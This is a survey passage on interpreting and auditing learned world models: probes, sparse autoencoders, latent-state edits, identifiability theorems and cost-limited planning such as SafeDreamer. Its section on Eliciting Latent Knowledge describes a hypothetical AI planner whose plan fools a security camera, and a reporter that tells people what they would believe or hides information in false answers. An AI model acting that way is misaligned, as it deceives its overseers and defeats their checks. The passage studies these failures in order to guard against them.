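In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models trained on Atari games. IRIS is a transformer that predicts codes for parts of the next frame, and DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion. The table gives linear probe scores on Breakout for the best layer of each model.

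| Quantity | Raw pixels | Untrained model | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | −1.21 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | −1.22 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | −1.14 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | −1.18 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training made the ball's position readable, since the same kind of probe failed on raw pixels and on an untrained model. The near-perfect scores for the paddle are less informative, because a probe could read its position from the pixels just as well. For the ball, an $R^2$ of 0.58 leaves a typical error of about 65 percent of the position's standard deviation, which would be far too imprecise to avoid a collision.

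A more powerful probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also compute the answer itself. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 and a small neural network scored 0.91. Zhang concludes that this layer stores the position in a nonlinear form. But the layer may also hold something close to the original picture, in which the probe located the ball. Training the same small network on raw pixels would help distinguish these explanations.

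The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of video. On IntPhys, the predecessor of IntPhys 2, probes on V-JEPA 2's early layers barely distinguished possible events from impossible ones. Accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the encoder, then declined towards the output. In videos of a single ball, speed and acceleration were readable from the first layers, but the direction of motion became readable only at about the depth where accuracy on IntPhys jumped. Probing only the last layer would therefore underestimate how much the encoder represents about physics.

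### Why predicting touch made stiffness readable

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested how training affects what a probe can read. They built PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object always looks the same, but its mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and contact stiffness $k$ change from one episode to the next. Away from the walls, and leaving out a small damping term, its velocity $v$ follows

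$$m\,\dot v = k\,d^{3/2}\,n - \gamma m v$$

where $d$ is how far the finger presses into the object and $n$ is the direction of contact. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's velocity, and drag determines how quickly the object slows down afterwards. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the peak in contact force but hardly affects the motion.

The world models were JEPAs with about five million parameters, trained on 4,000 episodes of 64 steps. At each step, the encoder received a small greyscale image. In some versions it also received touch readings, such as the peak force, and the finger's own position and velocity. A transformer combined the encoded history with the finger's actions and predicted the latent state 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some versions also had to predict the touch or finger readings 1 and 4 steps ahead. If $u$ stands for these readings, the loss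 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\Delta \in \{1,4,16\}} w_\Delta \lVert \hat z_{t+\Delta} - z_{t+\Delta} \rVert^2 + \sum_{\Delta \in \{1,4\}} w^u_\Delta \lVert \hat u_{t+\Delta} - u_{t+\Delta} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

After training, Tan and colleagues froze each model and used linear probes on the transformer's internal state. The table gives $R^2$ scores averaged over three training runs, for 16-step stretches that included contact.

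| Inputs | Predicted besides the latent state | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger, touch | Finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The second model received every touch reading, but a linear probe could not recover any information about stiffness from its state. The fourth received no touch readings but was trained to predict them, and its probe scored 0.43. The loss explains the difference. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the state, so information reduces the loss only if it changes that average. Stiffness barely changes the next images, so keeping it in the state hardly reduces the loss of a model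 that predicts only their latent states. Stiffness does change the force of the next contact. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of contact frames in the touch loss from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the score for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.

A low score could also mean that the sensor data contained no information about the quantity. To check this, Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate each quantity directly from the images, finger and touch readings. It scored 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness, so the sensor data contained much more information about these quantities than the linear probes recovered from the latent states. These scores are not upper limits on what can be estimated from the data. A similar network that received only the actions and the object's path, extracted from the images, scored −0.03 for stiffness, well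 below the 0.43 of the world model that received images and predicted touch. The full images may have contained clues in the movement of the finger.

Predicting further ahead had a similar effect on motion. With the stronger of two SIGReg weights, models that predicted only the next step scored 0.05 for the object's position and 0.11 for its velocity. Predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these scores to 0.90 and 0.35. A small difference in velocity hardly changes the next frame but clearly changes the one 16 frames later.

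On recordings from a real robot arm, probes could read the current force from the trained model's internal state only when force was both an input and a prediction target. On unfamiliar tasks, the probes scored 0.88 when the model received and predicted force, −0.16 when it only received it, and −0.21 when it only predicted it. But an untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91, because the force reading passed through its random layers largely intact. Training with force as a target therefore preserved information that training on the latent state alone would have made unreadable. For force 0.4 seconds in the future, the model that received and predicted force scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the untrained network.

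### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

To measure whether a forecast uses a quantity, Tan and colleagues compared how strongly the forecast and the true outcome depend on it:

$$S = \frac{\text{slope of the forecast against the quantity}}{\text{slope of the true outcome against the quantity}}$$

A value of 1 means that the forecast responds as the physics does, and 0 means that it ignores the quantity.

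The model that received and predicted everything used drag in its forecasts, but linear probes had trouble reading drag from its internal state. They scored only 0.12 for drag during contact. They did better while the object was gliding freely, but still much worse than the recurrent network trained on the sensor data, which scored 0.99. Yet the model's forecasts of how far the object would glide had an $S$ of 1.04, almost exactly right. An auditor who relied on the probes would have wrongly concluded that the model largely ignored drag.

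The opposite happened when Tan and colleagues gave a model extra training targets that depend directly on the three quantities. A probe could then read drag almost perfectly during glides, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. This mistake is more dangerous for a robot, because the probe would suggest that the model had the right information while its forecasts got the effect of drag backwards.

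The extra targets also raised the probe score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48. For the predicted effect of a push, $S$ rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error did not fall. Stiffness was different because the models already had to predict contact force, and their forecasts depended heavily on stiffness.

A further experiment suggests that the problem was partly how the models learned to make predictions. Tan and colleagues froze the model that had extra targets and trained new prediction networks on top of it. Networks trained to predict future latent states had an error of 0.34 for the effect of a push, on a scale where predicting no effect gives 1. Supplying the true mass, drag and stiffness reduced the error only to 0.33. Networks trained instead to predict the difference between pushing and not pushing had an error of 0.19, without being given the true values.

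The same change also reduced the error to 0.19 in a model without the extra targets, even though its forecasts hardly depended on mass ($S$ was 0.06, compared with 0.60). A low average error therefore does not prove that a model distinguishes a light crate from a heavy one. These results come from small models in a two-dimensional world, and larger models may behave differently. The tests could be repeated in any simulator that lets an engineer vary one quantity at a time.

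### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what an engineer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. One number in a neural network often plays a part in several unrelated concepts, and researchers hope that each feature will correspond to only one. They then look at when a feature is active. If it is active whenever a gripper closes, for instance, it may represent grasping or something else that tends to happen at the same time.

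The usefulness of this method for world models remains largely untested. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied it to two robot policies instead. They replaced a policy's hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the simulated robot continue. In a middle layer of the policy OpenVLA, the reconstruction preserved 99.9 percent of the variation in the state, but the success rate fell from 68 percent to 0. OpenVLA selects each movement from a set of fixed values, so a small error can lead to the wrong one, and the robot often stopped moving. The policy π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of more than 95 percent at every layer tested. Small errors can also build up in a world model's rollouts, so a good reconstruction score would not guarantee that the model still predicts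 accurately.

Jin and colleagues also matched features to events, such as a grasp, then changed those features one at a time. In OpenVLA, changing features that matched events reduced success, but the part of π0.5 that processes images and language hardly responded to changes in single features. Jin and colleagues identified events from the path of the robot's hand, so their method would miss an object that slipped without altering that path.

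Different training runs can also produce different features from the same network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists this among the method's known failures, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and concepts split across several features. Because of such splitting, a feature labelled "pedestrian" might cover only some pedestrians.

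### Changing the state to see what the forecast does

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses certain information is to change that information in its internal state. A researcher can take a probe's weights as a direction $\hat w$, shift the state $h$ to $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$ and run the model from there. For strong evidence, the forecast should change as expected, its unrelated parts should stay the same, and random shifts of equal size should not have the same effect.

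Zhang shifted IRIS's state along the direction a probe used to read the ball's position. Larger shifts changed the predicted next frame more, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the position information, but larger shifts in almost any direction might have the same effect. Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions or check whether the ball moved to the expected place.

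In their test with collisions and hidden objects, Liu and Chen trained three types of model three times each. For all nine trained models, a probe correctly identified every sequence as showing free motion, a collision or a hidden object. They then removed the part of the state along the direction most associated with contact. This raised the prediction error during contact by 0.0032 on average, while removing a matched random direction raised it by about 0.0014. The difference is good evidence that the models used the contact-related information.

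For hidden objects, removing the direction associated with object permanence raised the error by 0.0071, but removing a random direction raised it by about 0.0085. The forecasts were sensitive to changes in the state, but the chosen direction was no more important than a random one. Without the random comparison, the 0.0071 increase would have looked like evidence that the models relied on a specific memory of hidden objects.

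In video models, shifting the internal state along a single direction may have almost no effect. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion recorded in V-JEPA 2's state, then used a probe to decode the motion from the encoder. After a shift along one direction in the state, the decoded motion was still more than 80 degrees from the target, but shifting along dozens of directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree. Because they measured the encoder's state and not the model's forecasts, the experiment does not show that the model would predict motion in the new direction.

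They also disrupted short-range attention, which compares nearby patches and moments, at the depth where direction becomes readable. The probe's score for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78 to 62 percent, while accuracy at recognising objects in still images hardly changed. The two affected abilities seem to share this processing, but their results appear in almost unrelated parts of the state, so an engineer can't assume that one internal variable for motion serves every purpose.

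In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) used a plausibility probe's weights to shift VideoMAE's internal state, which changed the model's judgements of whether events were physically plausible. Changing these judgements is not enough for a planner, because a planner acts on the sequence of events that follows from a state.

### Starting a different future with one change

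In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a single change could start a whole alternative rollout. Their recurrent model had a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicted the motion of two discs that could collide with each other and with the walls. They trained it on ordinary sequences and on copies in which one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity suddenly changed.

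For 1,024 such pairs, they subtracted the hidden state of the original from that of the altered copy and found the few directions that accounted for most of the differences. A simple linear rule then calculated how far to move along each direction, using the discs' true positions and velocities and the requested change. With four directions, the edit is

$$z^* = z + U_4 c$$

where the columns of $U_4$ are the directions and $c$ holds the four amounts. The researchers made this edit once and let the model run for 12 steps without observations or further corrections.

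Four directions were enough, but one or two were not. Liu and Chen then repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained models, testing sequences with and without collisions separately. A model passed if at least 80 percent of the rollouts in each group closely followed the intended future. Two models passed. The third reached 97 percent on sequences with collisions but only 71 percent on those without. Random changes of the same size failed in all three models, and edits meant for the other disc or another moment also failed to produce the intended future.

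The same directions worked up to two steps before or after the moment for which the researchers had calculated them. They could also change a disc's horizontal and vertical velocity together, although the researchers had fitted the linear rule only to single changes.

Edits to position did not pass the controls. Rollouts with these edits met the basic accuracy criterion, but so did rollouts with no edit or a random one. The requested shifts were at most 0.2 units in an arena 10 units wide, so the criterion may have been too loose to detect them.

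This is better evidence than a change in a probe's reading, because the model carried the altered velocity through later motion and collisions. But the rule needed the exact position and velocity of both discs, which a robot with a camera would not have. The researchers had also trained the model on similar alterations.

### Why the relevant directions move

The effect of the edit lasted for all 12 steps of the test, but it did not stay in the four original directions. To see how this can happen, suppose a state consists of a ball's position and velocity, and each step adds the velocity to the position. Raising the velocity by 1 changes the state by $(0, 1)$. The difference from the unedited rollout is $(1, 1)$ after one step and $(12, 1)$ after 12 steps. Less than 1 percent of the squared length of that last difference lies in the original direction, even though the edit still has its full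 effect.

In a neural network, the way each step mixes the numbers also depends on the current state. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, traced this mixing with the matrix of derivatives $J_k$, which approximates how a small difference $\delta_k$ at one step turns into a difference at the next:

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx J_k\,\delta_k$$

In three trained models, only 0.8 to 13.7 percent of the squared size of the change remained in the original four directions after one step. When Chen and Liu used these matrices to update the directions, the updated directions contained 87 to 97 percent of it after one step and 88 to 98 percent after 12 steps. Four directions could therefore still describe most of the change, but they moved over time and differed for each sequence.

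Chen and Liu then tested whether the updated change still had the right effect. They added it to the original rollout at later steps and let the model continue. In nine models, this recovered 74 to 103 percent of the improvement from the original edit, and more than 85 percent in nearly every case. An LSTM, another type of recurrent network, gave similar results with six directions, although for that model they calculated the starting change from its own state in the altered sequence.

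The linear approximation is much less accurate for predicting the effect of a full-sized edit from the start. Over the next eight steps, its typical error ranged from 19 percent to 116 percent of the size of the effect, with larger errors when the edit changed a collision. An engineer therefore could not undo an edit several steps later by subtracting the original vector.

### Models with several levels, and how far to trust the methods

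All of these interventions used models that update at a single rate, so the layers that Joseph and colleagues examined are not slower levels. For models with slower levels, the evidence comes mostly from probes, such as those on H-JEPA, and from decoded subgoals. The closest to an intervention was a test of the clockwork model. When its developers hid the opening frames from the top level, the model's forecasts lost the wall textures.

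The PokeWorld results are a reason for caution about probes on upper levels. Whether a probe succeeds or fails at reading a pedestrian's position there may not show whether that position affects the forecast. A stronger test would be to copy the upper state from a scene with a pedestrian into an otherwise identical scene without one, and check whether the lower level's forecasts change as expected.

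Even a well-controlled intervention does not establish what the changed part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three findings that researchers often confuse: that a state contains information, that the network uses it, and that a particular component performs a particular role. In an example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect exaggerates the silenced region's contribution.

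The opposite error is also possible. Removing a component may have little effect even if the network normally uses it, because other parts of the network can partly compensate. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a component is supposed to do, then predicting which quantities should change and when, and which should stay the same.

Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious safety failures, and they warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. Their review mainly covers transformers, and they consider applying its methods to other designs an open problem. Many of the world models that planners use, including DreamerV3's, are recurrent.

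## When good prediction implies the right internal structure

Probes and interventions test one trained model at a time, whereas a theorem could show that every model of a certain kind that predicts well must also represent the right variables. Such a theorem needs extra assumptions, because accurate prediction alone does not determine how a model stores what it predicts.

Suppose a model's latent state holds two numbers, a robot's position $p$ and the level of a hazard $h$, such as the heat of a nearby pipe. A second model rotates both axes by 45 degrees and stores

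$$u = \frac{p-h}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{p+h}{\sqrt 2}$$

If the first model's predictor is $f(z, a)$ and $R$ is the rotation, the second can use $R f(R^\top z, a)$ and a decoder that first undoes the rotation. The two models then make identical forecasts, so testing their predictions can't distinguish them. But $u$ mixes position and hazard, so it is 1.41 both when the robot is at position 3 with a hazard of 1 and when it is at position 2 with no hazard.

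An engineer with labelled examples of the hazard could undo this rotation with a linear probe. A model that stores $p$ and $h + p^3$, with a matching predictor, also makes the same forecasts, but a linear probe could not recover the hazard from it exactly.

Variables are identifiable, under stated assumptions, if every model that fits the data as well as possible recovers them up to a specified kind of transformation. Let $s$ be the true variables and $z$ the learned state. Recovery up to a rotation means $z = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Component-wise recovery, which is stronger, means that each learned number depends on exactly one true variable, though the order and scale may differ.

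### Recovery up to a rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that LeJEPA can achieve the weaker kind of recovery. The version they analyse has no actions. It encodes two nearby moments, pulls the two latent states together, and uses SIGReg to keep the states as a whole close to an isotropic Gaussian. The true variables must also be Gaussian and independent, and must all drift at the same rate:

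$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how closely each moment resembles the last.

The proof splits each learned number into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two moments, the part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$. If the parts have shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of the variance, the correlation of the whole is

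$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while a feature that is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Training favours the highest correlation, so it removes the nonlinear parts, but it cannot remove the rotation because an isotropic Gaussian is the same in every direction.

In practice, training doesn't reach the exact minimum of the loss, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect model. For example, if there are two variables with $\rho = 0.9$, the loss is 5 percent above its minimum, and the learned state has exactly the right variances and correlations, then the average squared distance between the learned state and a rotated copy of the true state is at most about 0.12, compared with a total variance of 2.

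In simulated worlds that satisfied the assumptions, linear probes recovered up to 2,048 variables almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.999. For a simulated arm with two joints, the results depended heavily on the data. When Klindt and colleagues trained the model on images of random, Gaussian joint angles, the $R^2$ was 0.95. They then used recordings of an arm controlled by a trained policy. With pairs of consecutive frames, a probe scored 0.71 for the first joint and −0.03 for the second. With frames eight steps apart, the scores were 0.80 and 0.78.

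The recordings violated several assumptions. A policy with a goal keeps the arm in a small range of positions, the joints have limits, and the second joint changed roughly twice as fast as the first. Yang, in *Close Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, points out that the fastest variable must change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of 0.99 from one moment to the next and a fast one has 0.95. The square of the slow variable then has a correlation of 0.98, which is higher than the fast variable's. If training controls only variances and correlations, a model with room for two numbers would do better to store the slow variable and its square than to store the slow variable and the fast one.

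A pedestrian stepping off a kerb changes much faster than the street around them. In half of the environments used to test H-JEPA, speeds of change also differed by more than a factor of two. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables, steady statistics and additive noise, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution. Hazards are unlikely to be Gaussian, since a gate is either open or shut and most accidents are sudden and rare.

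The latent state must also be large enough. When the true world had eight variables and the model had room for fewer, the model recovered some well and the others poorly. Klindt and colleagues do not establish which variables a model keeps, so it may not keep the ones that represent the hazard.

Recovery up to a rotation, where it holds, is enough for some kinds of planning. Rotation preserves distances, so a plan that minimises the distance to a goal is the same in the learned space as in the true one. In the arm test, plans made with the model trained on random angles were about as short as plans made with the true angles. But a rule such as "keep the hazard below 0.5" depends on a particular direction in the space, which the theorem does not identify. An engineer would still need labelled examples of the hazard to find it.

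### Using actions to separate causes

Actions can remove the ambiguity that the rotation leaves. Suppose position and hazard change randomly and independently at each step, each with a variance of 1. The changes in the rotated pair $u$ and $v$ are then also independent, and nothing distinguishes $u$ and $v$ from the true variables. Now suppose that one action, such as opening a valve, raises the variance of the hazard to 4 without affecting position. Under that action, the changes in $u$ and $v$ have a correlation of −0.6. A model that has to predict $u$ and $v$ separately cannot represent this correlation, so its loss on that action is about 0.22 nats higher than it would be with the true axes.

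*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem about component-wise recovery. For $d$ variables, the theorem requires at least $2d+1$ actions (21 for ten variables) that change how the variables behave in sufficiently different ways. It also requires that each observation determine the full state. The paper's model, A-JEPA, predicts a separate mean and variance for each latent number, and both can depend on the action. A second term in the loss keeps the model from discarding information.

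Liu and colleagues tested this by matching each learned number with a true variable and averaging the strength of the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect separation. In simulated systems, the score rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell to 0.53 as they hid more of the observation. Working out which variables influence which others was harder, and the best score was about 0.70 out of 1.

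On four visual tasks, A-JEPA separated the variables better than LeWM and PLDM did. On one of them, a nonlinear decoder recovered nearly the whole state from PLDM's latent state ($R^2 = 0.989$), but PLDM's separation score was only 0.485. A model can therefore contain almost all the information about a scene and still mix the variables together.

Liu and colleagues also trained A-JEPA on video of three types of robot and tested it on two others. Its 20-step forecasts kept an $R^2$ above 0.90, while those of LeWM and PLDM got much worse. These scores measure how closely the forecasts match each model's own encoding of the real future, so they do not show whether that encoding contained obstacle positions.

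Real data are likely to break both conditions of the theorem. An image of a van can look the same whether or not a cyclist is hidden behind it, so the image does not determine the state. The other condition fails if even one variable behaves the same way whatever the robot does, such as the position of a child running past a robot arm or the temperature of a pipe that heats up on its own. Recordings of safe operation also contain little variation in actions near a hazard.

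In October, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) applied a similar theory to a pretrained video diffusion model in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*. They froze the model and trained only a small network on its latent states, using time or control commands as the extra information that separates the variables. Their theorem shows that each variable can be recovered separately under certain assumptions, which again include that the model's representation fully determines the state.

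The experiments achieved less than that. In simulations of a falling object, a robot and a two-legged walker, one version of the method retained almost everything about the state, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.998, but its separation scores were only 0.63 to 0.69. It correctly identified which variables influenced which for the falling object, but Sandilya and colleagues had supplied the number of influences on each variable and used the true states to align the learned ones. When they changed the walker's velocity command, the model predicted the right direction of change but underestimated the immediate effect. A planner relying on the model would therefore underestimate how quickly the walker responds.

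### What capable behaviour implies

One can also infer an agent's internal structure from what it can do, regardless of how it was trained. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which predicts both correlations and the effects of interventions.

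The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent should issue an ice warning if the chance of ice is above 10 percent. An examiner tells the agent that the temperature will be below freezing with probability $q$ and otherwise too warm for ice. If the agent starts to issue warnings at $q = 0.25$, it must be acting as if freezing weather produces ice 40 percent of the time, since $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$. The examiner can reconstruct the whole causal model by repeating this with other interventions. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak influences.

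Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as with a forecast or a diagnosis. This assumption excludes most robots, but Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the argument to decisions that do affect the environment.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that act on their environment to pursue many different goals. Each goal may contain up to $n$ sub-goals that the agent must reach in order. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another and fully observed by the agent, and its rules must not change.

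Their proof also relies on a switch between two options. Suppose that driving onto a bridge at speed causes a skid 10 percent of the time. An examiner asks the agent to choose between two goals for 100 crossings, either at most $r$ skids or more than $r$. An ideal agent chooses "more than $r$" while $r$ is small and switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 10, so its choices reveal a probability of about 10 percent. No crossings have to take place, because the examiner only needs to know which action the agent would choose.

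If $P$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat P$ the probability recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound guarantees little about rare accidents. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error for an outcome with a probability of 10 percent is at most 4.5 percentage points. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1 percent, it is at most 0.47 points, almost five times the probability. Lowering that limit to half the true probability would require an agent that can handle goals with about 8,900 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely event. An agent can therefore be highly capable and still have no useful estimate of how often it will injure someone.

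An agent that aims only at the next step needs even less, because it can choose the action most likely to succeed without representing how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that no one can infer useful limits on the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals, in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was small enough for an examiner to list every state. A robot with a camera has to deal with objects it can't see and a practically unlimited number of scenes, and the proof covers neither. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses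 a model to plan.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model that makes one kind of prediction well may be far from meeting these conditions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It accurately predicted where planets would go next, even in solar systems not in its training data. The researchers had generated every orbit using Newton's law of gravity, so they tested whether the model had learned that law.

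Vafa and colleagues tested the model with an inductive bias probe, in which they gave it a small amount of data for a new task and examined how it generalised. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the force on a planet. This model predicted forces badly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between sets of data.

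Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, without knowing the force that Newton later used to explain them, and the transformer may have done something similar. Extending an ellipse works well until something new happens, such as a rocket firing its engine. The transformer had no actions or goals, and nothing in its training required it to predict the effect of a push, so its failure doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Models of the board game Othello had the same problem. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next and not according to the whole board, although two boards with the same legal moves can lead to different games.

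*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure partly to the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could recover coordinates from its representations of the bins with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without an accurate representation of distance, the model had little chance of learning a force that depends on it.

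When Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, their transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. Two recent positions are enough to calculate a planet's next one, so the restriction built in a true fact about orbits. The same restriction would be dangerous in a driving model, which needs a longer memory to keep track of the cyclist behind the van. Being able to read force from a model's internal representations is weaker evidence than success on the test of Vafa and colleagues, because a model may use a readable quantity wrongly, as with drag in PokeWorld.

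### Asking a model what it represents

Even if a latent state contains the right variables, someone has to connect them to human concepts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked how to train a system to report what a model represents when people cannot check the answer.

In their example, an AI system controls the doors and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and a planner chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond after placing a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would show a safe diamond, but the predictor's latent state might still represent the theft, because the theft explains why the picture is there.

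An engineer could train a reporter, a network that reads the latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would supply the correct answers for cases they understand. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One reports what the latent state represents, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If people mislabelled a few thefts as safe, the second reporter would fit the training data better than the first.

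Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the first reporter, and looked for a plausible case in which each would fail.

| Proposal | Reply |
|---|---|
| Give the people who label the cases more sensors, more time and help from other AI systems | Some tampering may still fool them, and the reporter can learn to predict what people with this help would believe |
| Favour the simplest reporter, since human reasoning is complicated | If the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them may be more complicated still |
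| Favour the fastest reporter, since simulating a person takes a lot of computation | Translation may also take a lot, and the predictor may already contain a model of people that the reporter can reuse |
| Penalise answers that contradict each other | A person can be wrong about the diamond and still have consistent beliefs |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system make predictions | The reporter can hide the useful information in the wording of false answers |

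These replies show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often each would fail in practice. Better labels could still expose many kinds of tampering.

Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting a world model from an agent's behaviour could help people audit agents that know more about an environment than their supervisors do. To do this in the vault, however, the examiner would have to give the agent goals that refer to the diamond's true location, and the proof assumes that the agent can observe that location.

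Component-wise recovery would make the reporter's task easier. If one latent number depended only on whether the diamond was in the vault, an engineer could restrict the reporter to that number, leaving it little room to simulate a person. But the theorems behind this recovery assume that the observation determines the state, and in the vault a real diamond and a good picture of one produce the same image. The predictor could still infer a theft from the actions that led up to it, but the theorems don't guarantee that it would store the theft separately from what the camera shows.

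## Using predicted futures to avoid harm

An engineer can train a small network to predict harm from a latent state without translating the whole state into human concepts. The training data are recorded moments that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A planner can then apply the network to every step of a rollout, give each plan a predicted harm score, and reject plans that score above a limit. The labels cover only harm that people recognised in the recordings, so a theft hidden from the camera would count as harmless.

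### Limiting the predicted cost

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a cost predictor of this kind to DreamerV3. In the main tests, simulated robots had to reach targets, press buttons or push a box, and incurred a cost whenever they touched an obstacle or entered a danger zone.

At each step, the planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each. It then scales the cost up to a whole episode. Leaving out a discount for later steps, a plan passes if

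$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat c_t < b$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost of step $t$, $H$ is the length of the plan, $L$ the length of the episode and $b$ the limit. With an episode of 1,000 steps and a limit of 2, the predicted cost of all 15 steps together must stay below 0.03. If a collision costs 1, the planner therefore rejects any plan with a predicted collision risk of 3 percent or more.

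If enough plans pass, the planner keeps those with the highest reward. If too few pass, it ignores reward and keeps the plans with the lowest cost. It draws new plans near the ones it kept, repeats this for six rounds and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. When every plan looks dangerous, the limit therefore doesn't stop the robot from acting on one that looks less dangerous than the rest.

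The limit is 2 and not 0 because the cost predictor makes small errors. It may output a value slightly above zero even in a completely safe state, so no plan would pass with a limit of zero.

A 15-step plan also ends before some dangers begin. One planner in the comparison had trouble avoiding moving obstacles even though it used the true simulator instead of a learned model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon and its lack of any estimate of later costs, although it also tried only 150 plans at a time. Two versions of SafeDreamer add such an estimate, called a cost critic, and a multiplier $\lambda$ that sets how heavily cost counts against reward. $\lambda$ rises while the cost of the robot's episodes exceeds the limit. One version takes the plans that pass and ranks them by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The other instead uses $\lambda$ to train a policy on imagined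 rollouts, so the robot can act without planning at every step.

The table compares that version with DreamerV3 on two more simulated tasks. In the car-racing task, the cost is the number of steps on which a wheel skids.

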